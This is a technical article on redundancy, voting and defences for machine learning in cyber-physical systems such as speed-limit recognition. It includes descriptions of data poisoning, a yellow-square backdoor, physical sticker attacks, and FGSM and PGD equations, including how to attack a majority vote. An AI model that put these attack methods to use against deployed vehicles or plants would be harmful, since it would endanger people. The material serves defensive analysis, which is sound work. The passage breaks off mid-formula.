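# Redundancy and protective mechanisms for machine learning in cyber-physical systems, in training and in use

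## What can be manipulated in a machine that learns and acts, and where can protection be placed?

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include cars, drones, factory robots, power grids and chemical plants. *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, 2021) identifies feedback control as the feature that distinguishes these systems from ordinary networks of connected devices. The computer uses sensor measurements to direct an actuator, such as a motor or a valve, which then changes what the sensors measure.

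In a growing number of these machines, a learned model does part of the computing. Engineers give a training program many examples, and the program adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the outputs match the examples. A car can learn to recognise road signs this way, but the method also gives attackers openings that a hand-written program does not. Engineers and researchers use three kinds of protection. Redundancy relies on several models, sensors or training runs that must agree. Protective layers filter, check or constrain what enters and leaves a model, during learning or in use. Hardened architectures secure the chips and memory the model runs on and place simple, trusted controllers around it.

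### The control loop, and a car that reads speed limits

A controller works in short, repeating cycles, which Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues describe in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*. In each cycle, the controller looks up its objective, such as a set speed, reads the actual speed from a sensor, compares the two and calculates how hard the actuator should push. The physical process responds, and the next cycle begins with a new measurement.

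Speed-limit recognition is a useful example of a learned model inside such a loop because European law now requires it. From 7 July 2024, a new vehicle needs intelligent speed assistance to be registered in the European Union, according to *Advanced vehicle systems* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Noerr. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to determine the limit within 2.0 seconds of the vehicle passing a sign and, in a road test, to have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance. The system can either just warn the driver or slow the vehicle by cutting engine power and, in cars and vans, by braking gently. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder.

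In a car that reads speed-limit signs, the loop starts when the camera takes a picture (sensor). A neural network finds the sign and outputs "80" (learned perception). Software compares 80 with the speedometer reading (decision) and lowers the engine's torque (actuator). The car slows (physical process), and the camera takes its next picture from a new position. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that each stage in an autonomous machine feeds the next with little human oversight, so an error in perception can spread to planning and control. If the network outputs "30" on a motorway, the car will slow down needlessly even if every later stage works perfectly.

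The European approval test does not cover deliberate manipulation, so a car can pass without ever having been tested on an altered sign. The test uses signs without significant damage, and the regulation lists vandalism among the kinds of damage it excludes.

Before the network reaches the car, people collect pictures of signs, label them, and train the network on them. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) divides training into two alternating steps: the network calculates an output for each picture, and the training program adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between that output and the correct label. The program goes through all the training pictures many times, and engineers check the result on pictures they held back. Training generally takes place on a third party's cloud servers, and the finished model then runs on a small computer in the vehicle.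 Running a trained model on new inputs is called inference, or "test time" in much of the research literature.

A car's machine-learning model stays in service for a long time. The European Commission requires manufacturers to keep the speed-limit function reliable for at least 14 years after building the vehicle, and to supply map updates at least once a year if the system uses maps. Every update gives an attacker another chance to insert bad data or altered software.

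### Four places to attack

An attacker can manipulate the machine's training data, its training process, the scene it senses or the sensor itself, and its stored weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and what the attacker controls.

Poisoning means inserting, removing or altering training data to change what a model learns. Someone who contributes pictures to the sign collection could label a few hundred "50" signs as "80". A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds pictures of signs that carry a small yellow square, all labelled "120". The trained network handles ordinary signs correctly and passes its checks, but it outputs "120" whenever a sign carries the yellow square. NIST notes that for this kind of backdoor, the attacker has to plant the pattern during training and later place it in front of the camera.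 In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker does not control the labels.

An attacker can also target the training process by tampering with the training code or with an open-source library that the code uses. In federated learning, where many participants train one model together by sending updates to a central server, a participant can send harmful updates. A supplier can also deliver a model that contains malicious code.

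At inference the attacker can change the input instead of the model. This is an evasion attack, and the altered input is an adversarial example. In the usual formulation, the attacker looks for a change δ to an input x such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f is the model and the size of δ is at most ε. This limit, the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to be able to make. The change can be made to the sign or to the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) presents a dotted camera sticker that works without tampering with the objects in view, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each sign separately. The attacker can also change the data between sensor and model. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tank of sulphuric acid. The attacker slightly falsifies the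 flow readings, the model that should detect anomalies raises no alarm, and the tank overflows.

Finally, the model in the car is a set of numbers stored in memory. An attacker who can change the right numbers changes the car's behaviour without altering the data or the camera, and a memory error can do the same by accident.

### The stop-sign demonstration

The best-known early evasion attack on a physical object used a real stop sign and some black and white stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a single pattern that would work from many viewpoints, since a moving car photographs a sign from constantly changing distances and angles. Their algorithm searches for the pattern δ that minimises a sum of three terms:

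λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the weight of that term. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce. The last term covers many pictures xᵢ of the sign, some real and some with synthetic changes of brightness and position. For each picture, Tᵢ bends the pattern to fit the view, and J measures how far the network's output is from y*, the label the attacker wants. The researchers shaped the mask to resemble graffiti, which most people ignore.

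They tested the stickers on a small network of their own that recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. In the stationary test, it labelled the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the network gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A majority vote over successive frames would therefore also have given the wrong label. Similar stickers made for a second network, trained mainly on German signs, succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

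The conditions favoured the attack because the researchers had full access to both networks and cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they used a looser, partly random crop, the first network gave the intended wrong label only 70% of the time, though it still failed to recognise the stop sign 90% of the time.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the same images and videos through two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both found the altered signs about as well as clean ones. They suggest this is because a classifier labels a picture that already consists mostly of a sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in a whole street scene. The box the detector draws is never quite accurate, so the pattern appears in a different part of the box each time. They saw no evidence at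 the time that any physical pattern could fool a detector. Such evidence soon followed. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their method fooled detectors, and NIST describes another attack, ShapeShifter, that was designed to do so.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports large-scale measurements on commercial sign-reading systems, which commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. This makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could trigger the memory. The same memory could help an attacker make a non-existent sign appear, because a single false detection may persist. The original stickers show that an attacker can make a sign-reading network fail in a chosen way, but they are a poor guide to how often a commercially available car would be fooled.

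### Attackers, and faults without an attacker

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as what they can manipulate. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, yet NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker without access can also train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on others.

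Researchers disagree about which of these attackers to take seriously. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey because they consider them less realistic in working cyber-physical systems. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker can reverse-engineer a vehicle and obtain a close approximation of its model. Excluding white-box attacks is plausible for a fenced-off plant, but Eykholt and colleagues' argument is more convincing for a car, which anyone can buy and take apart. Assuming the stronger attacker is also safer when judging a defence. According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attackers but later failed against stronger ones. NIST therefore calls for evaluation with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

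Many failures involve no attacker. Shafique and colleagues distinguish security from reliability on this basis, because variation in chip manufacturing, memory errors and harsh surroundings can corrupt a network's output without anyone intending it. These faults may produce the same symptoms as an attack, but their statistics differ. Random faults mostly occur one at a time, so engineers can estimate their frequency and calculate the chance that two coincide, whereas an attacker chooses the moment and the component and can repeat whatever worked.

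### What the physical process changes

Mertoguno and colleagues report that control loops commonly run at 1 to 1,000 cycles per second, so at the fast end a protective check has to finish within a millisecond. Small on-board computers also have tight limits on memory and energy, and Shafique and colleagues warn that they cannot run the more resource-intensive defences. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues object to running several models side by side in a vehicle because this adds delay and hardware. Olowononi and colleagues stress that failures are also more serious than in office computing, since they can injure people and wreck equipment.

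Inertia offers some protection because heavy objects change speed slowly. Designers normally make the control cycle fast enough for inertia to damp out an error that lasts only a few cycles. The speed-assistance rules cap deceleration at 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, a false command lasting a hundredth of a second would slow the car by roughly 0.1 km/h, and one lasting five seconds would slow it by roughly 54 km/h.

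Defenders can use this margin to recover. If a machine can tolerate losing control for a time T_d and restoring its controller takes T_r, a failure must be detected within T_d − T_r. This requirement is part of a condition that Mertoguno and colleagues set for one family of self-recovering controllers. Inertia helps less against a misread sign. If the car keeps the false limit in memory, the controller adjusts towards the wrong speed in every cycle, and each command is correct for that target.

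### Copies, votes and shared flaws

Engineers have long dealt with random faults by installing redundant copies of a component. In dual modular redundancy, two copies do the same work. Comparing their outputs shows whether they disagree, but not which copy is wrong. Triple modular redundancy adds a third copy and a voter that selects the majority output, which is correct as long as no more than one copy has failed and the voter works. The gain in reliability depends on how reliable each copy is and whether the copies fail independently.

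Redundancy relies on parts failing independently, but an attacker can make them fail together. If a manufacturer loads the same sign-reading network onto three computers, a vote will mask a memory error in one of them. If the three share a camera and somebody puts stickers on a sign, all three networks output the same wrong speed limit, so the vote can't detect the error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a failure of several redundant parts at once for a shared reason. Mertoguno and colleagues argue that cyber attacks readily cause such failures because an attacker can force faults in many components simultaneously, and a hijacked controller may keep working without any obvious sign of trouble. Likewise, sound that resonates with a drone's motion sensor will probably disable an identical backup.

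The copies therefore need to differ. Controllers can run on different processors. In N-version machine learning, several different models process the input, or one model processes several versions of it, and the system combines the outputs by vote. The speed-limit car can also check its camera against an electronic map, which the European rules permit as a source. A sticker on a sign does not change the map. Different models trained for the same task offer less certain protection, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool the others.

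When a failure is detected, a fail-safe system gives up its function and goes to a state in which it does no harm, while a fail-operational system continues to perform its function, perhaps less well. Two copies can be enough for a fail-safe design, because any disagreement between them can trigger the shutdown. A fail-operational design needs a majority or some other trustworthy way to carry on. A drone in mid-air cannot simply switch off its motors, but speed assistance can be fail-safe because the driver remains responsible for the speed and the European Commission requires a constant warning light when a failure stops the system from meeting its requirements.

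Either design works only if the failure is detected. The regulation's prescribed checks cover electrical failures and conditions such as a blocked sensor. They don't cover a confident misreading of an altered sign, so the warning light stays off. A fail-safe response also lets attackers switch the function off whenever they can provoke a disagreement.

The three families of protection apply at different points in the life of the model:

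| Family | During training | During inference |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several training runs on separate parts of the data; comparison of updates from many participants | Several models, sensors or physical predictions that must agree |
| Protective layers | Filters for suspicious records; training on adversarial examples with correct labels | Input cleaning; monitors that watch inputs, outputs or effects |
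| Hardened architectures | Restricted access to data, code and training servers | Error-resistant chips and memory; a simple fallback controller that can take over |

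## How much reliability do several models add when nobody is attacking?

Identical copies of a program share the same design mistakes, so a vote among them cannot correct those mistakes. Software engineers faced this problem long before learned models were common, and in 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming to address it. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on the same input, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

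*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses of multi-version programming. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Two versions were enough because both designs were fail-safe.

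### The arithmetic of a two-out-of-three vote

Suppose three models each give a wrong answer on a share p of inputs, and their errors are independent. Exactly two of them err with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three err with probability p³. The vote fails in both cases, so its failure rate is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.05, this comes to 0.7%, about one seventh of a single model's error rate. If p is above one half, the vote does worse than a single model.

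Now suppose that a fifth of each model's failures are common to all three. The models then all fail together on 1% of inputs, and voting cannot correct these failures. Each model's other failures, on about 4% of inputs, remain independent, and by the formula they make the vote fail on roughly another 0.5%. The total is about 1.5%, twice the figure for full independence. Going from three models to five would cut the failure rate from 0.7% to 0.1% if all errors were independent, but only from 1.5% to 1.1% with the shared failures. Adding more models cannot bring it below 1%.

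### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

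The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had passed several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference, or if the program crashed.

Each program was very reliable on its own: six never failed, and the worst was right on 99.0% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 such inputs would be expected, so the observed count was 100 standard deviations too high. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

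Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numerical precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input where the second did. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university does not explain them.

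A likelier explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for all the models. For example, three models might always be right on 90% of inputs and wrong half the time on the other 10%, giving each an error rate of 5%. On the hard inputs, p is one half, and by the formula the vote also fails half the time. The vote is therefore wrong on 5% of all inputs, the same as a single model, even though the models never influence each other.

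Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and wrote that N-version programming might still work, but less well than the independence theory predicts. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli raise a separate objection in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

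*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) closely repeats the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed, but if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

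Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar result on 224 programming problems with twelve language models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

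### From programs to trained models

Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, applied the idea to learned models, where a small change in the input can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Diversity can therefore come from running different models on the same input (model diversity) or from running one model on several views of the same scene, such as images from two cameras (input diversity).

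Machida describes each kind with one number. Let f₁ and f₂ be the error rates of two models, the first being at least as good as the second. The number α is the share of the first model's errors that the second model also makes, and β is the chance that a model which errs on one view errs on the other view too. The probability that both outputs are wrong is then

- α·f₁ for two models with one input,
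- β·f₁ for one model with two inputs,
- [(β − f₁)·α + f₂]·f₁ for two models with an input each.

With error rates of 20%, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, these come to 10%, 8% and 6%. The calculation counts the system as failed only if both outputs are wrong, so when only one is wrong, something else has to pick the right answer. For a design that stops whenever the outputs disagree, the figures are upper limits on how often it gives a wrong answer.

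Extra versions of a learned model take much less work to produce than extra versions of a program, because they need more computation but no more programming. Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) point out in *New Wine in an Old Bottle* that a system could therefore run hundreds of them. How much the versions differ depends on what the designer changes. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *NV-DNN*, varied the training process, the network design and the training data on two standard image collections, and found that separate training data reduced shared errors the most. However, each model then learns from fewer examples unless the developers collect more. Separate data can also limit the harm from bad training records.

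Another option is to combine different kinds of model. *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) pairs transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with other types.

### When the majority is wrong

In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, a second paper from the same year, Machida (2019) measured how reliable such combinations are. He trained a convolutional network (a common design for image recognition), a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between classes) to read handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, the network made 109 errors, the forest 293 and the support vector machine 296.

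If the three models' errors were independent, a majority vote would fail on about 15 images. Machida estimates 193 failures from the actual overlaps, many more than the network makes alone. The forest and the support vector machine corrected the network on 20 images, but both were wrong on 104 that it had read correctly. A vote among three models beats the best of them only if the other two correct its errors more often than they outvote its correct answers. A vote among three neural networks of different design came closer but still brought no gain, with 90 errors against 89 for the best network alone.

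A similar thing happened with 45 pictures of Belgian stop signs. The simplest of three networks read them all correctly, but the other two failed on the same two pictures and would have outvoted it. The simplest network was the least accurate of the three across all 62 kinds of sign, so nobody choosing by overall accuracy would have picked it for stop signs.

Machida uses two measures to describe a group of models without choosing a voting rule. Let S be the set of test inputs and Eᵢ the inputs on which model i errs. Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one model gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right:

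Coverage = 1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ E_N| / |S|

Certainty = 1 − |E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ E_N| / |S|

Adding a model can only raise coverage or leave it unchanged, and can only lower certainty or leave it unchanged. Any voting rule ends up between the two:

certainty ≤ reliability ≤ coverage

Combining models can give the right answer only when at least one of them is right, so the share of inputs where this happens, called coverage, is the upper limit on accuracy. Any sensible voting rule keeps an answer that every model gets right, so the share of inputs where all of them are right, called certainty, is the lower limit. For the three models that read digits, certainty was 95.6%, coverage was 99.3%, and the majority vote was 98.1% accurate.

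By the same numbers, a fail-safe system that acts only when all three digit readers agree would accept a wrong answer on at most 0.7% of images, compared with 1.1% for the network alone, but it would give no answer on at least 3.7%. Machida recommends using disagreement as an alarm in this way. His experiments do not compare it with the obvious alternative, a single network that declines to answer when its own confidence is low.

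Input diversity, which Ammann and Knight had proposed for ordinary software as *Data Diversity*, gave more extreme results. Machida fed his convolutional network four versions of each digit: the original, one shifted by two pixels, one rotated by 20 degrees and one with added noise. Coverage rose to 99.6%, higher than with three different algorithms, but certainty fell to 90.3%. For the stop signs, the same treatment cut certainty to 29% without improving coverage.

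### Voting rules

The voting rule determines how a system balances certainty against coverage. Suppose three networks read a traffic sign. The first gives "80" a probability of 0.95, the second gives "30" 0.50 and "80" 0.40, and the third gives "30" 0.55 and "80" 0.40. A simple majority picks "30". Soft voting averages the probabilities and picks "80" because the first network is much more confident than the others. Weighted voting would also pick "80" if the first network's past accuracy gave it more weight than the other two combined. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines weights and confidence for three sign-reading networks.

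An object detector needs different rules because it draws boxes around an unknown number of objects. The system first groups boxes that have the same label and overlap enough, then decides which groups to keep. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

| Rule | What it outputs | What it does with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | The answer most models give | Drops the minority answer, even a correct one; three different answers leave no winner |
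| Weighted | The answer with the most weight behind it | Lets one strong model overrule two weak ones |
| Soft | The answer with the highest average probability | Lets a confident model overrule hesitant ones, whether it is right or wrong |
| Affirmative | Every object that any detector reports | Keeps all disputed objects, so it misses fewer but also keeps more false ones |
| Consensus | Objects that at least half the detectors report | Keeps a disputed object only if it has enough support |
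| Unanimous | Objects that all detectors report | Drops all disputed objects, so it removes false ones but misses more real ones |

For emergency braking, the affirmative rule makes the car less likely to overlook a pedestrian and more likely to brake unnecessarily. The unanimous rule has the opposite effect.

### Five cameras and seven detectors in a simulator

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) adapts coverage and certainty to object detection. The original measures count a whole picture as an error if a model misses one object in it. The new ones count each missed or falsely reported object separately, then average the share of errors in each picture over all pictures.

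The researchers collected images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that provides the true position of every object. In one set-up, five cameras on the front of the car, 30 centimetres apart, each took 2,000 pictures, and the same small detector, YOLOv8n, processed them all. In the other, five detectors of different design processed the pictures from the central camera. They also scored the combined output by mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when more objects are found and lower when there are more false reports. It uses a different scale from coverage and certainty, so it need not fall between them.

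| Versions | Cameras: coverage | Cameras: certainty | Cameras: mAP, consensus | Detectors: coverage | Detectors: certainty | Detectors: mAP, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.402 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.394 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.374 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.559 |

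More cameras made the combined output worse under all three rules, partly because the researchers scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre. An object seen from the side appears in a slightly different place or behind something else. The outermost cameras scored only 0.206 and 0.243 on their own. A real system would have to correct for the shift before comparing boxes, so the result is weak evidence about well-aligned cameras.

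Combining different detectors helped, though less than the table suggests. The table starts from YOLOv8n at 0.522, but RetinaNet, another of the five, scored 0.588 alone. Four detectors under the consensus rule improved on that by only 0.021, and adding the fifth, the weakest, erased that gain. The peak at four may also be partly due to the rule, since "at least half" means two out of four but three out of five.

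Nagao and Machida then added two more YOLO models and tried all 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Detectors of different design covered each other's errors best. The pair FCOS and SSD reached a coverage of 0.929, compared with 0.869 for three YOLO models together. Nagao and Machida advise adding a third detector that has low certainty with both members of the pair, since it tends to be right about different objects. RT-DETR met this condition for FCOS and SSD and raised coverage to 0.947, the highest of any group of three.

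Yet that group had an mAP of at most 0.557, below RetinaNet alone. High coverage means that a right answer is among the outputs, but simple voting rules often fail to pick it. The best group of three under any rule scored 0.593, barely above RetinaNet's 0.588. These results come from one simulated town, and the researchers did not try rules that merge boxes according to confidence.

### Reloading and replacing versions

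A group of models can also become less reliable while in service. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) lists transient hardware faults and changes in the kind of input among the causes of unreliable output. If a memory error changes a model's weights, the model may keep giving wrong answers until somebody restores the weights. Voting hides the errors of the first such model, but the system then has no reserve when a second one goes wrong.

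Rejuvenation deals with this by reloading each model from a clean copy at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. Suppose harmful corruption strikes each of three models independently, once per 1,000 operating hours on average. Without reloading, each model has a 63% chance of being corrupt after 1,000 hours, and the chance that at least two are corrupt is 69%, so a majority vote is less reliable than a single model. With a reload every 10 hours, the chance that at least two are corrupt never exceeds 0.03%.

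The system should reload one version at a time, so that the other two can still check each other. The clean copy needs protection too, since reloading from a corrupt copy would spread the corruption to every version. Reloading doesn't fix learned mistakes. If a country redesigns its speed-limit signs, the old weights will misread them as often after the reload as before, and engineers have to replace the version with one trained on pictures of the new signs.

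### The price in computation and delay

Three models of similar size need about three times the computation and memory of one. The delay depends on how they run. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If a network needs 15 milliseconds, running three in turn on one processor takes 45, which is too slow to keep up. Running them in parallel on three processors takes 15 milliseconds plus the time for the vote, though the voter has to wait for the slowest model or decide without it. Makino, Phung-Duc and Machida (2021), in *A Queueing Analysis of Multi-model Multi-input Machine Learning Systems*, study such delays with the mathematics of waiting lines, because an architecture that reduces errors can also slow down or speed up a safety-critical system.

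The acceptable delay depends on the function. European rules give speed assistance systems 2.0 seconds to determine a new limit, which is ample time to run several networks one after another, while a steering controller may need a new value within milliseconds. An alternative to running several models is to take a vote over one model's outputs for successive pictures. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to process those pictures anyway, and at 30 pictures per second a vote over three of them adds about 67 milliseconds of delay. But successive pictures look nearly the same, so a model that misreads a sign in one will often misread it in the next.

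## Do several models still help when the attacker aims at all of them?

In ordinary use, a vote among models fails mainly on inputs that are hard for most of them. An attacker can search for such an input, and the search is easier because inputs that fool one model often fool others, a property called transferability.

### Why one altered picture fools several models

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, the gap between its output and the correct label. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction in one step:

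x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss and y is the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and limits each pixel's total change to ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.03 allows a change of 3% of the full range.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) explains transferability by comparing gradients. If two models' gradients point in similar directions, a change that raises the loss of one also raises the loss of the other. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces this similarity to the training data, following a conjecture by Ilyas and colleagues. Some features of a picture, such as the shape of a sign, survive small changes. Others are faint pixel patterns that people do not notice but that correlate with a particular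 label. Networks learn both kinds because both improve accuracy. Networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn similar faint patterns, and a small alteration can overwrite such a pattern and mislead every network that relies on it.

Adding ordinary models does little against an attacker who aims at all of them. Yang and colleagues trained groups of three, five and eight networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They attacked these groups with adversarial examples made for other groups trained in the same way. At ε = 0.02, accuracy fell from about 94% to 0.1% for three networks and to zero for five and eight. The test was strict, since a picture counted as correct only if the group classified all 30 altered versions of it correctly.

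### How to attack a vote

An attacker who has the models does not need to rely on transfer. The one technical obstacle is that a majority vote jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker can replace the vote with the average of the three models' probabilities,

F(x) = ( f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) ) / 3

and run PGD on F. Each step needs three gradients instead of one, so the attack takes about three times as much computation as an attack on a single network.

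Differences between the models can force the attacker to make a larger change. Suppose that three models vote, that a change of length m in a model's most harmful direction is just enough to fool it, and that each model's loss rises linearly near the original picture. If all three models have the same harmful direction, a change of length m defeats the vote. If the directions are at right angles, the attacker has to fool two models and needs m in each of two directions, for a total length of √2·m, or about 1.4m. The three directions can be at most 120 degrees apart, and at that angle fooling two models takes 2m. Even ideal diversity among three models would therefore only double the required change. Real networks are not linear, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that diversity makes the attack modestly harder without preventing it.

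### Three sign readers under attack

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida) tests its voting rules against both FGSM and PGD. It trains three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same German traffic signs. It uses half of the 12,630 test pictures to set the weights and the other half to measure the results.

The weights depend on how dangerous each model's errors are. A severe error, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80, counts for 10 points, a minor confusion for 1, and a harmless one for 0. A model's risk score is its average number of points per picture, and its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to that score. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. Weighted soft voting multiplies each model's probabilities by its weight before adding them up.

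FGSM did little damage. At ε = 0.03, AlexNet still read 93.0% of the signs correctly and the majority vote 97.7%. PGD was much more harmful:

| | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, PGD at ε = 0.03 | Severe errors, PGD at ε = 0.03 | Accuracy, PGD at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 539 | 41.6% |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 195 | 51.3% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 118 | 51.1% |
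| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 338 | 61.7% |
| Soft voting | 98.3% | 61.9% | 66 | 61.9% |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.4% | 62.2% | 48 | 62.2% |

The voting rule barely affected accuracy but greatly affected the number of severe errors. Averaging probabilities cut severe errors from 338 to 66, and the severity weights cut them further to 48. The majority vote made more severe errors than VGG16 or EfficientNetB0 alone. A likely reason is that the system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed.

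Gao, Wen and Machida do not state whether they calculated the altered pictures for a single network or for the vote, but the voting system must have received different pictures from the ones used to attack EfficientNetB0 directly. They also tried weighted voting without probabilities, where EfficientNetB0 holds more than half of the total weight and so decides every case by itself. Without an attack, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 have identical results, with 98.16% accuracy and 16 severe errors each. Under PGD at ε = 0.03, however, EfficientNetB0 scored 55.5% and the weighted vote 60.7%, so the pictures given to the voting system harmed it less.

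The results at ε = 0.05 also suggest that the attack did not test the majority vote properly. A larger budget allows every change that the smaller one did, so a well-aimed attack should do at least as much damage. The single networks lost another 4 to 6 percentage points, while the vote lost 0.05 points. This difference would be expected if the pictures were calculated for one network, such as AlexNet, and the extra strength went into fooling that network more thoroughly. It could also arise if the attack did target the vote but stopped too early, after only ten steps. In either case, 61.7% is not a good estimate of how the vote would fare against an attacker who optimises against it properly.

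The advantage of voting was also smaller on a second dataset, which contains Arabic traffic signs. Under PGD at ε = 0.03, majority voting scored 91.0%, EfficientNetB0 alone scored 92.1%, and weighted soft voting scored 93.1%.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

The sign readers differed only in their design. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 train the models in a group together, with an extra term in the training objective that rewards differences between them.

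Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, lets all members agree on the correct label but makes them disagree about the wrong ones. Shown a dog, one network might give "dog" 0.7 and "car", "frog" and "ship" 0.1 each, while another gives its remaining 0.3 to "plane", "truck" and "cat". An attacker who pushes the first network towards "car" would then not push the second towards the same answer. Training minimises

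sum of the members' losses − α·H − β·log(ED)

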